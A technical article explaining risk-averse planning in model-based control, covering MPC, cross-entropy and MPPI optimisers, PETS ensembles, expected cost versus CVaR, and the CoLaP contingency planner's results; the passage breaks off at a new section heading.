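# Risk-averse planning in model-based control: taking account of the spread of predicted outcomes

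## How a planner predicts and scores possible futures

Risk-averse planning is a family of methods for choosing actions whose outcomes are uncertain. It belongs to model-based control, in which a controller simulates possible courses of action before choosing one. The controller uses a dynamics model, a function that predicts a system's next state from its current state and an action. The controller assigns each simulated future a cost, a number that is higher for worse outcomes, and favors plans with low costs. Because the future is uncertain, a single plan can lead to many different costs, which the planner must combine into one number to compare plans. Planners usually take the average. Risk-averse planners replace or supplement the average so that a plan with occasional very bad outcomes ranks below a steadier one.

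The methods draw on control engineering and on reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. Researchers often call a dynamics model learned from data a "world model". *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) explains that in reinforcement learning the term often means a function that predicts the next state and one that predicts the reward. Reward is cost with the sign reversed, so maximising reward minimises cost.

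### The control loop on a small race car

For *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control*, Williams, Drews and colleagues (2017) drove a one-fifth-scale electric car around a dirt track for more than 1,700 laps, at speeds that tested the limits of its grip. The car was 0.9 metres long and weighed 22 kilograms.

The car's state is seven numbers: two for position, then heading, roll angle, forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate. An action is a pair of numbers, steering and throttle. The cost rises when the car misses its requested speed or leaves the track, and jumps sharply in a collision. Williams and colleagues recorded 30 minutes of human driving, including zigzags, hard braking and deliberate slides, and fitted two dynamics models to the recordings, one of them a neural network.

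Either model predicts only one short time step ahead. To look further, the planner feeds the predicted state back into the model with the next action, and repeats. A chain of predictions under one sequence of actions is a rollout, and its length is the horizon. On the car the horizon was 2.5 seconds, which at 40 steps per second means 100 predictions. The cost of a rollout is the sum of the costs at each step, plus a final cost for the state where it ends. A longer horizon lets the planner account for later consequences, but it also gives small model errors more steps to grow.

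Model predictive control (MPC) uses these predictions to choose actions. The controller measures the current state, searches for a sequence of actions with a low predicted cost, and executes only the first action. Then it measures the new state and plans again, using the rest of the old plan as its starting guess. The car repeated this loop 40 times a second, with 1,200 rollouts each time. This required about 4.8 million calls to the dynamics model per second, which its onboard graphics processor handled in parallel.

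Every candidate in the search is an open-loop plan, a fixed sequence of actions that doesn't adjust to what the car observes along the way. The controller as a whole does respond to observations because it replans from each new state, which is why *Learning Sampling Distributions for Model Predictive Control* (2022) describes MPC as a feedback policy. The planner still scores each candidate as if the car could never correct course, even though the controller will replan a fortieth of a second later.

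### Searching for a good action sequence

A plan for the car consists of 200 numbers, two for each of 100 steps, so no planner can try every possibility. The simplest approach, random shooting, draws many sequences at random, predicts the outcome of each, and picks the one with the best score. It scales badly because the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the dimension of the input (Honda, 2025, *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference*). Two common optimisers make better use of the samples.

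The cross-entropy method (CEM) concentrates its samples over several rounds. It dates from the 1990s, when Rubinstein devised it to estimate the probabilities of rare events. Pinneri, Sawant and colleagues (2020), in *Sample-efficient Cross-Entropy Method for Real-time Planning*, set out the version that MPC uses:

1. Start with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution for every action in the sequence, each with its own mean and variance.
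2. Draw many sequences from these distributions and compute the cost of each one with the dynamics model.
3. Sort the sequences by cost and keep the best few, the "elites".
4. Refit the means and variances to the elites, usually blending them with the old values, because a handful of elites has to determine a large number of parameters.
5. Go back to step 2. After a fixed number of rounds, execute the first action of the mean sequence.

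The standard method adds independent noise to each action in a sequence, so the sampled motions tend to jitter around the starting point. Pinneri and colleagues used noise that is correlated over time and kept some elites between rounds and between control steps. They also executed the best sampled sequence, whereas standard CEM executes a mean sequence whose cost it never computed. With these changes they needed 2.7 to 22 times fewer samples. *Bilinear World Models* (2026) uses a version of their method that carries the best five sequences from each round into the next.

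Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) uses every sample, and in its basic form it needs only one round. The planner takes its current plan, adds random perturbations to make K variants, and rolls each variant out to get costs J₁ to J_K. Each variant k then receives a weight:

wₖ = exp(−Jₖ/λ) / Σⱼ exp(−Jⱼ/λ)

The new plan is the weighted average of the sampled sequences. The parameter λ, called the temperature, controls how strongly the weights favour low-cost sequences. Suppose three sequences have costs of 10, 12 and 20. With λ = 2, their weights are about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.005, so the third has almost no influence. With λ = 10, the weights are about 0.46, 0.37 and 0.17, much closer to a plain average. In practice, the program first subtracts the lowest cost from every cost, which leaves the weights unchanged and stops the computer from rounding them all to zero. The full version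 on the race car also adds a term for control effort.

CEM with two elites would have given the same three sequences weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Williams and colleagues see it as a weakness that CEM weights all elites equally, however different their costs. They ran CEM on the car too, but held the spread of its sampling distribution constant, as in MPPI. Otherwise the spread shrinks quickly once CEM settles on a good plan, and on a moving car a good plan can become a terrible one within a few time steps.

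Honda calls MPPI the most widely used method of its class, and *Sampling at Scale* (2026) applies the same update to planning for several agents at once. But averaging plans can be dangerous when a car can pass an obstacle on either side, because the average of a good left-hand plan and a good right-hand plan may steer into the obstacle.

The exponential in MPPI can favor risky action sequences. If the dynamics are noisy and the planner runs a single rollout per sequence, a sequence gets a large weight when its rollout has a low cost by chance. *Learning Sampling Distributions for Model Predictive Control* therefore calls MPPI's objective "risk-seeking". The objective is based on −λ log E[exp(−cost/λ)], where E is the average over random outcomes. For example, a gamble with equal odds of costing 0 or 20 has an average cost of 10, but with λ = 5 the formula gives about 3.4, because the exponential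 gives the zero-cost outcome much more weight. Honda's formulation avoids this by averaging the cost over the predicted states first and applying the exponential only to that average.

### Predicting many futures with PETS

CEM and MPPI can both run on a single predicted future per action sequence, and some of the largest current systems work that way. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 8 billion parameters to predict how the features of a camera image will change as a robot moves. CEM then searches for the actions whose predicted result is closest to a goal image. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) used the same scheme for a robot arm. Planning in *RoboJEPA* takes several seconds. On a real arm, the largest model succeeded in 67% of grasping trials, 50% of lifting trials and 27% of pick-and-place trials. The *RoboJEPA* models are deterministic and predict one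 outcome, with one cost, for each action sequence, so the planner has no spread to consider, whatever rule it uses to rank plans.

A model that predicts a spread of outcomes must represent two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the system itself. A car slides a little differently on loose dirt each time, even with identical steering, and more data does not remove this variation. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data. If the training data contains no fast left-hand corners, many models fit it equally well but predict different outcomes there. Recording some of these corners would reduce these differences.

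Chua, Calandra and colleagues built PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), a planner that represents both, and described it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018). A lot of later work on risk in learned models starts from PETS.

Aleatoric uncertainty enters through the output of each network. Instead of a single next state, the network outputs a Gaussian distribution, with a mean μ and a variance σ² for every state variable. For one variable with observed value s, training minimises

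(s − μ)²/σ² + log σ²

Predicting a larger variance reduces the penalty for a prediction error but increases the logarithm term in the loss, so the network minimizes the loss by predicting a variance that matches the real noise. At states far from the training data, the loss does not constrain the variance, and Chua and colleagues found that it occasionally fell to zero or became extremely large. They therefore kept it within the range of values it took on the training data.

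To capture epistemic uncertainty, PETS trains an ensemble of five networks on the same task. Each network has its own dataset, drawn at random with replacement from all the transitions recorded so far, so each dataset omits some transitions and repeats others. The networks' predictions tend to agree near the data and diverge farther from it.

To score an action sequence, PETS starts 20 particles at the current state. At each step, it samples each particle's next state from the Gaussian predicted by one of the networks. By the end of the horizon, the particles' trajectories are 20 samples from the predictive distribution, which is the model's probability distribution over possible trajectories under that action sequence.

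Chua and colleagues tried two ways of matching particles to networks. TS1 reassigns each particle to a network at every step, while TS∞ keeps each particle on the same network up to the horizon. A good argument for TS∞ is that the real dynamics do not change from one step to the next, so each network represents one consistent guess about them, and the effects of that guess should build up along the path. TS1 mixes the guesses along every path, which limits how far apart the differences between them can push the particles.

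TS∞ also makes it possible to separate the two uncertainties. Group the particles by network, and the variance of any predicted quantity splits into two parts:

total variance = average variance within the groups + variance of the group averages

The within-group part is aleatoric, since particles that share a network differ only through random draws, and the between-group part is epistemic, since it reflects disagreement among networks. Suppose five groups of four particles predict the car's distance from the centre line one second ahead, with group averages of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8 metres and a variance of 0.01 square metres inside each group. The aleatoric variance is 0.01 and the epistemic variance is 0.044. Most of the uncertainty comes from one network that disagrees with the others, and more driving data could reduce it. With only four particles per group, the averages are noisy,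 so the epistemic figure includes some aleatoric variance. This calculation isn't possible under TS1 because it has no such groups.

In 2018 PETS was attractive because it needed so little data. On four simulated tasks (balancing a pole on a cart, reaching and pushing with a robot arm, and running with a two-legged "half-cheetah"), it matched the final performance of proximal policy optimisation, a standard method that learns without a dynamics model, in fewer than 100 trials. On the half-cheetah it used 125 times fewer samples than proximal policy optimisation and eight times fewer than soft actor-critic, a more data-efficient method.

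The choice of model accounted for most of the gain. Ensembles of probabilistic networks did best on every task except the cart and pole, and single deterministic networks did worst. How the planner carried uncertainty forward made only a small difference, even when Chua and colleagues replaced the particles with a single average prediction at each step. But with added noise, performance on the cart and pole was generally consistent only when the planner carried uncertainty forward. These results do not test safety. The main learning curves plot the best reward reached so far, averaged over ten runs, so a disastrous trial that follows a good one does not change the curve.

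PETS searches for its actions with CEM, in five rounds of 500 sequences, and ranks each sequence by a single number. Chua and colleagues write it as the reward summed over the horizon and averaged over the particles. In terms of cost, for an action sequence a and P particles, it is

J(a) = (1/P) Σₚ Σₜ c(sₜᵖ, aₜ)

where sₜᵖ is the state of particle p at step t. This is an estimate of the expected cost. The particles carry information about both kinds of uncertainty, but neither variance appears in the formula. Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the Uncertainty*, make exactly this observation about PETS, and their own planner adds separate terms for the two. Chua and colleagues had a different use in mind for the epistemic part, namely to direct exploration towards states where the model has something to learn, and they left it to future work. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*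 (2025) takes up that idea in a controller for cutting emissions: it keeps the fixed assignment of particles to networks and explores where the predicted variance is highest.

The spread of the particles affects PETS indirectly. As the particles scatter over a long horizon, the average cost of the distant steps depends less and less on which actions the planner chose, so those steps hardly influence the ranking. Chua and colleagues consider this an advantage. Because action selection "effectively ignores the unpredictable", PETS still works well when the horizon is too long, whereas a planner with a deterministic model relies on predictions distorted by accumulated errors. But PETS ranks two sequences with the same mean cost equally, even if the particles of one stay close together and a particle of the other ends in a crash.

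## What an average over predicted futures leaves out

Suppose the planner on a race car compares two ways through a corner. Plan A brakes early and always costs 10. Plan B carries more speed and costs 8 with probability 0.98, but with probability 0.02 the car slides into a barrier and the cost is 100. Plan B's expected cost is

0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 100 = 9.84

so a planner that minimises expected cost picks B. The standard deviation of B's cost is 12.88, which is larger than its mean. For A it is zero.

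The average includes the crash, which contributes 2 of the 9.84. The ranking would flip if a crash cost more than 108, or if its probability rose above about 2.2%. But the average doesn't otherwise reflect how the cost varies, so a plan that always cost 9.84 would tie with B.

A planner can end up choosing B in three ways. It may simulate only the average state, so that the crash never enters the calculation. It may simulate too few particles for any of them to crash. Or it may have the full distribution, compute 9.84 correctly, and rank the plans by that number alone. All three might be called "ignoring uncertainty", but more thorough simulation only helps in the first two cases, because in the third the planner already has the right average.

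### Simulating only the average state

A planner saves a lot of computation if it replaces the predicted distribution with its mean. It then computes the cost of the average state, C(E[x]), instead of the average cost, E[C(x)]. Suppose plan B normally keeps the car on its intended line, but a crash puts it at the barrier, 3 metres to the right. The average position is 6 centimetres to the right of the line. There is no barrier there, so the planner gives B a cost of about 8. Multiplying the cost of a crash by a thousand would not change B's cost, because the planner never evaluates the cost at the barrier.

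This shortcut is common in current world models. V-JEPA 2 (the V stands for video) is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a type of model that predicts abstract features of future images instead of pixels. Most JEPAs output a single prediction, and a network trained to minimise squared error tends to predict the average of the possible futures, which may resemble none of them. *VJEPA* (Huang, 2026) proposed a "variational" JEPA that outputs a probability distribution over future features. Huang argued that planners should sample from this distribution when the future can branch or when the uncertainty depends on the action, but did not test this in a planning experiment.

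*MDN-VJEPA* (Huang, 2026) includes a planning test in which a simulated robot has to get past a round obstacle with a radius of 0.18. Its model uses a mixture density network, which outputs several Gaussians and a probability for each. The planner chooses a sideways offset from 41 candidates, and the path then shifts at random to 0.24 above or below that offset. The cost is the length of the path, plus 8 for a collision.

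With an offset of zero, the robot passes 0.24 above or below the obstacle's centre and is safe either way. But the average of the two paths runs through the obstacle, so a planner that uses the average rejects this offset. With an offset of 0.22, the average path just clears the obstacle, but the lower path, which has a probability of about 58%, goes through the middle of it.

Huang ran both kinds of planner on the same trained model. The robot collided in 55.6% of runs when the planner used the average path and in 0.25% when it sampled from the full distribution. A planner with access to the true simulator collided in 0.18%. The average-path planner still collided in about 56% of runs when Huang varied the collision penalty from 2 to 16, because a penalty has no effect on a path that appears clear.

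The shape of the distribution also mattered. A model with a single Gaussian had to cover both paths with one broad curve, which put a lot of probability on the space between them. Its planner almost never collided, but its planned routes were 25% longer. Another model had separate branches but no noise around each one, and its planner collided in 6% of runs.

Huang designed this task so that the average is an impossible path. The robot's state is just a two-dimensional position, and the task involves no camera images or real hardware. The same shortcut made little difference in the PETS experiments. It does the most harm when the possible futures are far apart and the cost between them is very different from the cost at either one. In a separate prediction test where the branches nearly overlapped, Huang found that a single Gaussian was about as accurate as the mixture.

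### Drawing too few particles

Averaging the cost over particles avoids the impossible average state, but the sample may miss rare outcomes. With 20 particles, as in PETS, the chance that none crashes under plan B is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, and the estimated cost is then 8. If one particle crashes, the estimate rises to 12.6 and the planner picks A. So the planner picks B about two-thirds of the time and A about one-third, by chance alone.

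A planner needs 149 particles for a 95% chance of drawing at least one crash, but far more to tell 9.84 from 10. With P particles, the standard error of the estimate is 12.88/√P, which falls to 0.16, the difference between the two plans, only at about 6,500 particles.

Searching over many candidates makes this worse because the search selects those whose samples happened to turn out well. Suppose CEM compares 500 sequences that all have plan B's distribution, each with its own 20 particles. About 334 of them will have no crash among their particles, and the elites will come from this group. The winner's estimated cost will be 8 even if a crash costs 1,000 and the true mean is therefore 27.84.

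The planning algorithm that Huang gives for VJEPA has an extreme version of this problem. Its stated aim is to approximate the minimum expected cost, but it draws only one rollout per candidate sequence and executes the first action of the sequence with the lowest-cost rollout. In 98% of draws it assigns plan B a cost of 8, however bad the crash is. MPPI with a single noisy rollout per sequence has a similar bias.

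### Ranking by the mean alone

Even with a perfect model and unlimited particles, the planner computes an expected cost of 9.84 for B and 10 for A, so it correctly picks B as the option with the lower expected cost. Huang calls minimising expected cost "risk-neutral" control.

The robot task hardly tests whether this matters. Huang also ran a planner that minimised the average cost of the worst outcomes, and it collided in 0.16% of runs, compared with 0.25% for expected cost. This planner had little room to improve on expected cost. A collision costs 8 and a typical path about 1.2, so minimising expected cost already leads to offsets where both paths are safe and short. The task has no equivalent of plan B, which usually has a lower cost but is occasionally disastrous. The large gap in collision rates is therefore evidence against planning on the average state, but it is little evidence about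 expected cost itself.

The mean also leaves out whether high costs at different steps tend to occur together. The expected total cost is the sum of the expected costs at each step, regardless of how the steps are related. Suppose a ten-step plan has a 10% chance of an extra cost of 1 at every step. The expected extra cost of the whole plan is 1. If the steps are independent, the variance of the total is 0.9. If the extra costs all occur together, the plan has no extra cost 90% of the time and an extra cost of 10 otherwise, and the variance is 9.

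A model can be good enough for computing an average but not for computing risk. Huang trained two models to predict ten frames of a simulated object that turns up, turns down or goes straight. One model chose a branch separately for each frame, and the other chose once for the whole trajectory. Both covered all three branches at every frame, with similar accuracy. But 99.6% of the trajectories from the frame-by-frame model switched branches, while none from the other model did. For a cost summed over frames, the two models would give similar averages but could give very different spreads.

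### How spread in the state changes the average cost

A planner that is risk-neutral about cost can still be sensitive to spread in the state, because that spread can raise or lower the expected cost, depending on the shape of the cost function.

The standard cost in classical control is quadratic. Let x be the state's deviation from the goal, with mean μ and covariance Σ, and let the matrix Q set the weight of each kind of deviation. Then

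E[xᵀQx] = μᵀQμ + tr(QΣ)

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. To derive this, write x as μ plus a random error with mean zero. The cross terms average out to zero, and the squared error leaves the trace term. With a single variable and Q = 1, the formula says that the expected square is the squared mean plus the variance.

Suppose one plan keeps the car an average of 0.5 metres from the centre line with a standard deviation of 0.1, and another averages 0.3 metres with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the cost is the squared distance from the line, the second plan has the lower cost at the average state (0.09 against 0.25), but the first has the lower expected cost (0.26 against 0.34). The expected cost penalises the less predictable plan without a separate term for risk.

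Huang uses this identity to show when planning on the average state is good enough. If the cost is quadratic and the prediction is a Gaussian whose covariance is the same for every action, the trace term is constant and can't affect the ranking of actions. The result extends to many steps if the dynamics are linear and the noise doesn't depend on the actions. A race car meets neither condition. Its slides become less predictable at higher speeds, and because its dynamics are nonlinear, running the model on the average state does not generally give the average next state.

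An expected quadratic cost depends on the variance of the state but not on the shape of its distribution. If a car is always half a metre off its line, to either side with equal probability, its position has a variance of 0.25 square metres. The variance, and therefore the expected quadratic cost, is the same for a car that is exactly on its line 99% of the time and 5 metres off it, to either side with equal probability, the other 1%.

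A cost that levels off can have the opposite effect and reward spread. Deisenroth and Rasmussen (2011), in *PILCO*, used one to train controllers from very little data. PILCO's dynamics model is a Gaussian process, which maintains a probability distribution over the functions that could have produced the data, so its predictions become more uncertain far from the data. PILCO improves a control rule between trials instead of replanning at every step, but it also minimises expected cost under the predicted distribution. In the version that Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen (2015), in *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control*, describe, the cost at distance d from the target is

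c = 1 − exp(−d²/(2σ_c²))

It is zero at the target, rises roughly quadratically nearby, and never exceeds 1. The parameter σ_c sets how quickly it levels off. For a one-dimensional Gaussian prediction with its mean at distance μ from the target and a standard deviation of s, the expected cost has an exact formula:

E[c] = 1 − σ_c/√(σ_c² + s²) × exp(−μ²/(2(σ_c² + s²)))

With σ_c = 1, increasing s from 0.1 to 2 raises the expected cost at the target (μ = 0) from 0.005 to 0.55. Far from the target, at μ = 3, the same increase lowers it from 0.99 to 0.82. The cost there is already close to its maximum, so outcomes even farther away add almost nothing, while the extra spread makes outcomes near the target, where the cost is low, more likely. A small increase in s lowers the expected cost whenever μ² is greater than σ_c² + s².

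Deisenroth and colleagues consider this an advantage. Early in learning, most of the spread comes from the model's lack of data, so PILCO explores poorly understood regions while it is far from the target and sticks to predictable behaviour once it is close. They avoided a quadratic cost because it weights the worst deviation along a trajectory too heavily, which makes the optimisation less useful while predictions are very uncertain. Deisenroth and Rasmussen report that PILCO learned to swing up and balance a pendulum on a real cart from only 17.5 seconds of experience.

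Fast learning on a pendulum is little evidence of how the cost function treats danger. A ceiling on the cost reduces the penalty for rare disasters. If the race car's cost levelled off at 20, plan B's expected cost would fall from 9.84 to 8.24. In PILCO, a crash far from the target gets no higher a cost than a harmless miss at the same distance, unless the designer adds another term.

### Uncertain states and uncertain costs

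The same spread in the state can raise the expected cost, lower it or leave it unchanged, so spread in the state is a poor substitute for spread in cost. Entropy is a common measure of spread in the state, and it is higher when the probability is divided among more possibilities.

Suppose plan A ends in a wide run-off area, where the car is equally likely to stop in any of 20 places, each with a cost of 10. The entropy of its final state is log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, while the standard deviation of its cost is zero. Plan B ends in one place if it succeeds and in another if it crashes. The entropy of its final state is 0.14 bits, but the standard deviation of its cost is 12.88. A planner that penalised the entropy of the final state would penalise plan A more than plan B, even though plan A is the safe one.

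Vlastelica and colleagues warn that ignoring high entropy in the predictions "may lead to very risky and unsafe behavior". They measure aleatoric uncertainty by the entropy of the Gaussians that the networks output, or by their average variance. Both are properties of the predicted states and don't depend on the cost function. A planner that already computes a total cost for each particle can calculate the variance of those totals with very little extra computation, but with 20 particles it would usually miss plan B's crash.

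The difference matters even more when the state consists of learned features, because these can include variation unrelated to the task. In the VJEPA paper's only experiment, Huang mixed a four-dimensional signal with a distractor in 20-dimensional observations and measured how much of each a linear readout could recover from the models' internal states or predictions. At the strongest distractor setting, the readout recovered 87% of the variance in the signal and 25% of the variance in the distractor from VJEPA's predictions. For a model trained to predict the raw observations, the figures were 58% and 45%. An ordinary deterministic JEPA did slightly better than VJEPA, with 93% and 18%. Predicting features filtered out much of the irrelevant variation, but an entropy penalty on VJEPA's predictions could still make a plan look risky because of the distractor.

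## The case for keeping expected cost

Expected cost ranks plan B above plan A, even if the designer would never accept B's 2% chance of a crash. Supporters of expected cost attribute this to the crash cost of 100 rather than to the averaging. They argue that if a crash is too bad to risk at those odds for a saving of 2, its cost should be higher than 100, and a planner with the right figure would choose plan A without any special rule for risk. On this view, a planner chooses a reckless plan either because the cost assigned to a disaster is too low or because the prediction leaves the disaster out.

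### What expected-utility theory requires

The argument rests on a theorem about preferences between gambles, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out the four conditions, or axioms, that it places on those preferences:

- Completeness: of any two gambles, either one is better or they are equally good.
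- Transitivity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a chance of A is better than the same chance of B, provided the rest of the gamble is the same in both cases.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks every gamble in the same order as the preferences do. Cost is utility with the sign reversed, so a planner with such preferences minimises expected cost.

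Continuity also lets the designer work out the cost of a crash. The designer sets the cost of the careful corner at 10 and the cost of the fast one without a crash at 8, then judges what probability p of a crash would make the two corners equally good. The cost C of a crash must then satisfy (1 − p) × 8 + p × C = 10, which gives C = 8 + 2/p. If the designer chooses 1 in 46, C is 100. At 1 in 1,000, C is 2,008, and plan B's expected cost rises from 9.84 to 48.

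The theorem justifies averaging utility, which may differ from the quantity the planner measures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* cites an example by Daniel Bernoulli from 1738: a rich man can sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for a 50% chance of winning 20,000, but a pauper can't, because each ducat matters more to someone who has few. The pauper can refuse the gamble and still maximise expected utility. Similarly, a designer who dislikes variation in lap times can build that dislike into the cost and then average as before.

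### Adding costs over time

Expected costs are easy to plan with because they add up. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, write the lowest expected cost from a state s as

J(s) = minₐ [C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) J(s′)]

where C(s, a) is the immediate cost of action a, T(s, a, s′) is the probability that it leads to state s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. This is the Bellman equation. The best action depends only on the current state, and whatever was the best policy at the start is still the best one later.

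Penalizing variance can make an agent choose an unnecessary cost. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, converted here to costs, chance first imposes a cost of 0 or 1 with equal odds, and the agent then chooses to add 0 or 1. Always adding 0 gives a total with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25. Adding 1 only when the first cost was 0 gives a total of exactly 1 every time. If each unit of variance adds more than 2 to the score, the second policy has the lower score and is preferred, even though the added cost only offsets a lucky first outcome.

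The four axioms don't by themselves imply that costs add up. They give a utility to each whole trajectory, which may not split into a sum over steps. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, show that a plain sum needs a further restriction on preferences. In the version by Bowling and colleagues for undiscounted costs, if a clean lap and a lap that ends in a crash are equally likely, and a scraped wheel is added to the start of one of them, the designer must not care which one.

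Someone who thinks troubles are worse when they come together violates this condition, and would object to the ten-step plan whose extra costs all occur at once. They can still satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but they need a utility for the whole trajectory, or a state that includes a record of what has already happened.

Supporters also cite two practical advantages of expected cost. The designer can specify how bad each outcome is without knowing how the environment works, as *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) points out. The designer also has no separate risk parameter to tune.

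### Contingent Latent Planning

Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes*, based a planner called Contingent Latent Planning (CoLaP) on this position. It tries to minimise the expected time to reach a goal, measured in chunks of five actions. If the agent never reaches the goal, the planner counts the full length of the episode.

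In their main example, the direct path to the goal takes 10 steps (one chunk each) but crosses thin ice. With probability 0.5 the agent falls through and stays stuck until the episode ends at step 50. The expected time is

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30

and a detour around the ice takes 20, so the detour wins.

CoLaP adds three components to LeWorldModel, an existing world model that compresses each camera image into an embedding of 192 numbers and predicts the next embedding. Chowdhury and colleagues didn't train this model any further. LeWorldModel's published planner makes one prediction per plan and scores each plan by how far the final embedding is from that of a goal image. On the ice, that prediction lies somewhere between crossing and falling in, and an agent that has fallen in near the goal can still get a good score.

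The first component is a small network that adds random offsets to the model's predictions to produce eight different futures for each plan. It was trained on 5,000 episodes not used to train LeWorldModel, because a model's errors on its own training data are misleadingly small. In each round of the search, all candidate plans share the same random numbers, which makes a plan less likely to win just because its random offsets were favorable.

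The second component estimates the fewest chunks needed to get from one image to another. Training pushes the estimate up for random pairs of images but keeps it to about 1 for consecutive pairs. The estimate also obeys the triangle inequality, so it is never higher for a direct trip than for one with a stop on the way. Agents in the data fall through the ice in one chunk, which keeps the estimate for falling in low. None of them climbs out, so the estimate for getting back rises until it levels off near a cap of 50. CoLaP therefore learns that a fall is irreversible without any labelled failures.

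The time estimate has to be asymmetric. If it were the same in both directions, the estimated time to climb out would be no longer than the time to fall in, and by the triangle inequality a fall would add at most one chunk to the estimated time to the goal.

CoLaP then counts the chunks before each future reaches the goal, adds the estimated time remaining at the end of the plan, and averages over the eight futures. The estimate is optimistic because it comes from the quickest route in the data. If the ice lies beyond the planning horizon, which is usually five chunks, the estimate is based on a safe crossing.

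The third component, branching, gives each candidate an alternative continuation that the agent can take after it sees what has happened. With two doors, one of them locked at random, guessing takes 14 chunks on average. Checking a switch that shows which door is locked takes 2 chunks but reduces the total to 12. A planner limited to fixed sequences counts the detour to the switch but not its benefit, because it can't make the choice of door depend on what the switch shows.

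### What the CoLaP experiments show

Chowdhury and colleagues tested CoLaP on nine simulated tasks, seven of which have an irreversible hazard that ruins a typical crossing half the time. They ran each method for 200 episodes per task and measured how often the agent reached the goal. The CVaR planner in the comparison ranks plans by conditional value at risk, which is the average cost over the worst fraction of outcomes. Here, that fraction is the worst two futures of eight.

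| Task (success rate, %) | Published planner | Mean, no branching | CVaR, no branching | CoLaP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice patch | 75.0 | 98.5 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| Cracked floor at one door | 39.0 | 76.0 | 79.0 | 83.5 |
| Random pushes, no hazard | 93.5 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
| Locked door | 0.0 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 71.0 |
| Robot arm, thin danger zone | 60.5 | 79.0 | 78.0 | 92.0 |
| Robot arm, wide danger zone | 57.0 | 66.5 | 63.0 | 90.5 |
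| Pushed block can fall into a pit | 37.5 | 15.0 | 10.5 | 13.5 |
| Pusher can fall into a pit | 46.0 | 44.5 | 36.0 | 50.5 |
| Carried cube can fall into a hole | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Average | 45.4 | 60.0 | 58.1 | 66.8 |

The 60.0% for the mean without branching is probably too low. Chowdhury and colleagues label this planner as using eight futures, but its scores and standard deviations on the ice, cracked-floor and two robot-arm tasks are identical to those of a 32-future run in their appendix. The eight-future run in their ablations (tests that remove one component at a time) averages 88.9% on those four tasks instead of 80.0%. If the other five scores are correct, using the ablation scores raises the nine-task average to about 63.9% and reduces CoLaP's lead from 6.8 points to 2.9.

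The ablations are better evidence for keeping expected cost than the main comparison. They cover the same four tasks, on which the planner almost always succeeds when the hazard is switched off. Without multiple sampled futures, the new time estimate or branching, success averages 55.4%. Sampling eight futures while keeping the old distance raises it to 61.9%, and using the new time estimate with a single prediction raises it to 67.9%. The two together reach 88.9%. Branching adds only 2.5 points to that, because there is nothing useful to observe before a fall.

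A planner has to predict the fall and also assign it a high enough cost, so improving only the prediction or only the cost helps little. Chowdhury and colleagues tested the effect of the cost alone by scoring the same eight futures with different costs, without branching. The asymmetric estimate gave 88.9% and a symmetric one 61.1%. They also gave the single-prediction planner more than 20 times as many candidate plans, and it improved noticeably only on the ice task.

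Averaging over more futures should give a better estimate of expected time, but CoLaP's success rate fell from 91.4% with 8 futures to 87.9% with 32, and from 88.9% to 80.0% without branching. Chowdhury and colleagues treat the decline only as a reason to stop at eight futures.

The comparison with CVaR is largely inconclusive. On the four ablation tasks, CVaR averages 79.9%, against 80.0% for the mean with 32 futures and 88.9% with eight, so the result depends on how many futures the CVaR planner actually used. Most of the 1.9-point gap in the nine-task averages comes from the two pit tasks, where planning works badly even without a hazard. The hazards are also too common to separate the two rules. If half of all crossings fail, the predicted futures include enough failures for both rules to favour the detour.

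A CVaR estimate over the worst quarter of eight futures averages only two of them, so it is very noisy when failures are rare. Plan B's true CVaR is 15.36. About 85% of the time, none of the eight futures contains a crash and the estimate is 8. The rest of the time, it is at least 54. A planner that uses the mean of the same eight futures misses the crash just as often.

In a cleaner test, Chowdhury and colleagues replaced the learned model with the true simulator and drew 64 futures per plan. With branching and expected time as the score, the agent always reached the goal on the ice task and succeeded in 87.0% of locked-door episodes. They then switched to a poorer cost, the sum of squared distances to the goal. Averaging this cost gave 87.5% success on the locked door, but the agent fell through the ice in 17.0% of episodes. CVaR reduced the falls to 4.0%, but success on the locked door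 dropped to 55.0%. Here CVaR only partly compensated for the poor cost, and it hurt performance on a task with no irreversible danger. They did not try CVaR on expected time in this experiment, so it doesn't show whether averaging or CVaR is better when the cost is right.

CoLaP does badly on the three manipulation tasks in the last rows of the table. Policies that learn actions directly from the data, without planning, do better on all three, and the best of them succeeds in 32.5% of the cube episodes, against 0.5% for CoLaP. Moving the cube barely changes LeWorldModel's embedding, so the planner drops the cube and matches the position of the arm. In the block task, the safe route around the pit takes longer than the planner looks ahead. The published planner pushes the block straight across and succeeds more often than CoLaP. Expected cost can't make up for a model that doesn't represent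 the cube or a horizon too short for the detour.

### Who sets the price of failure

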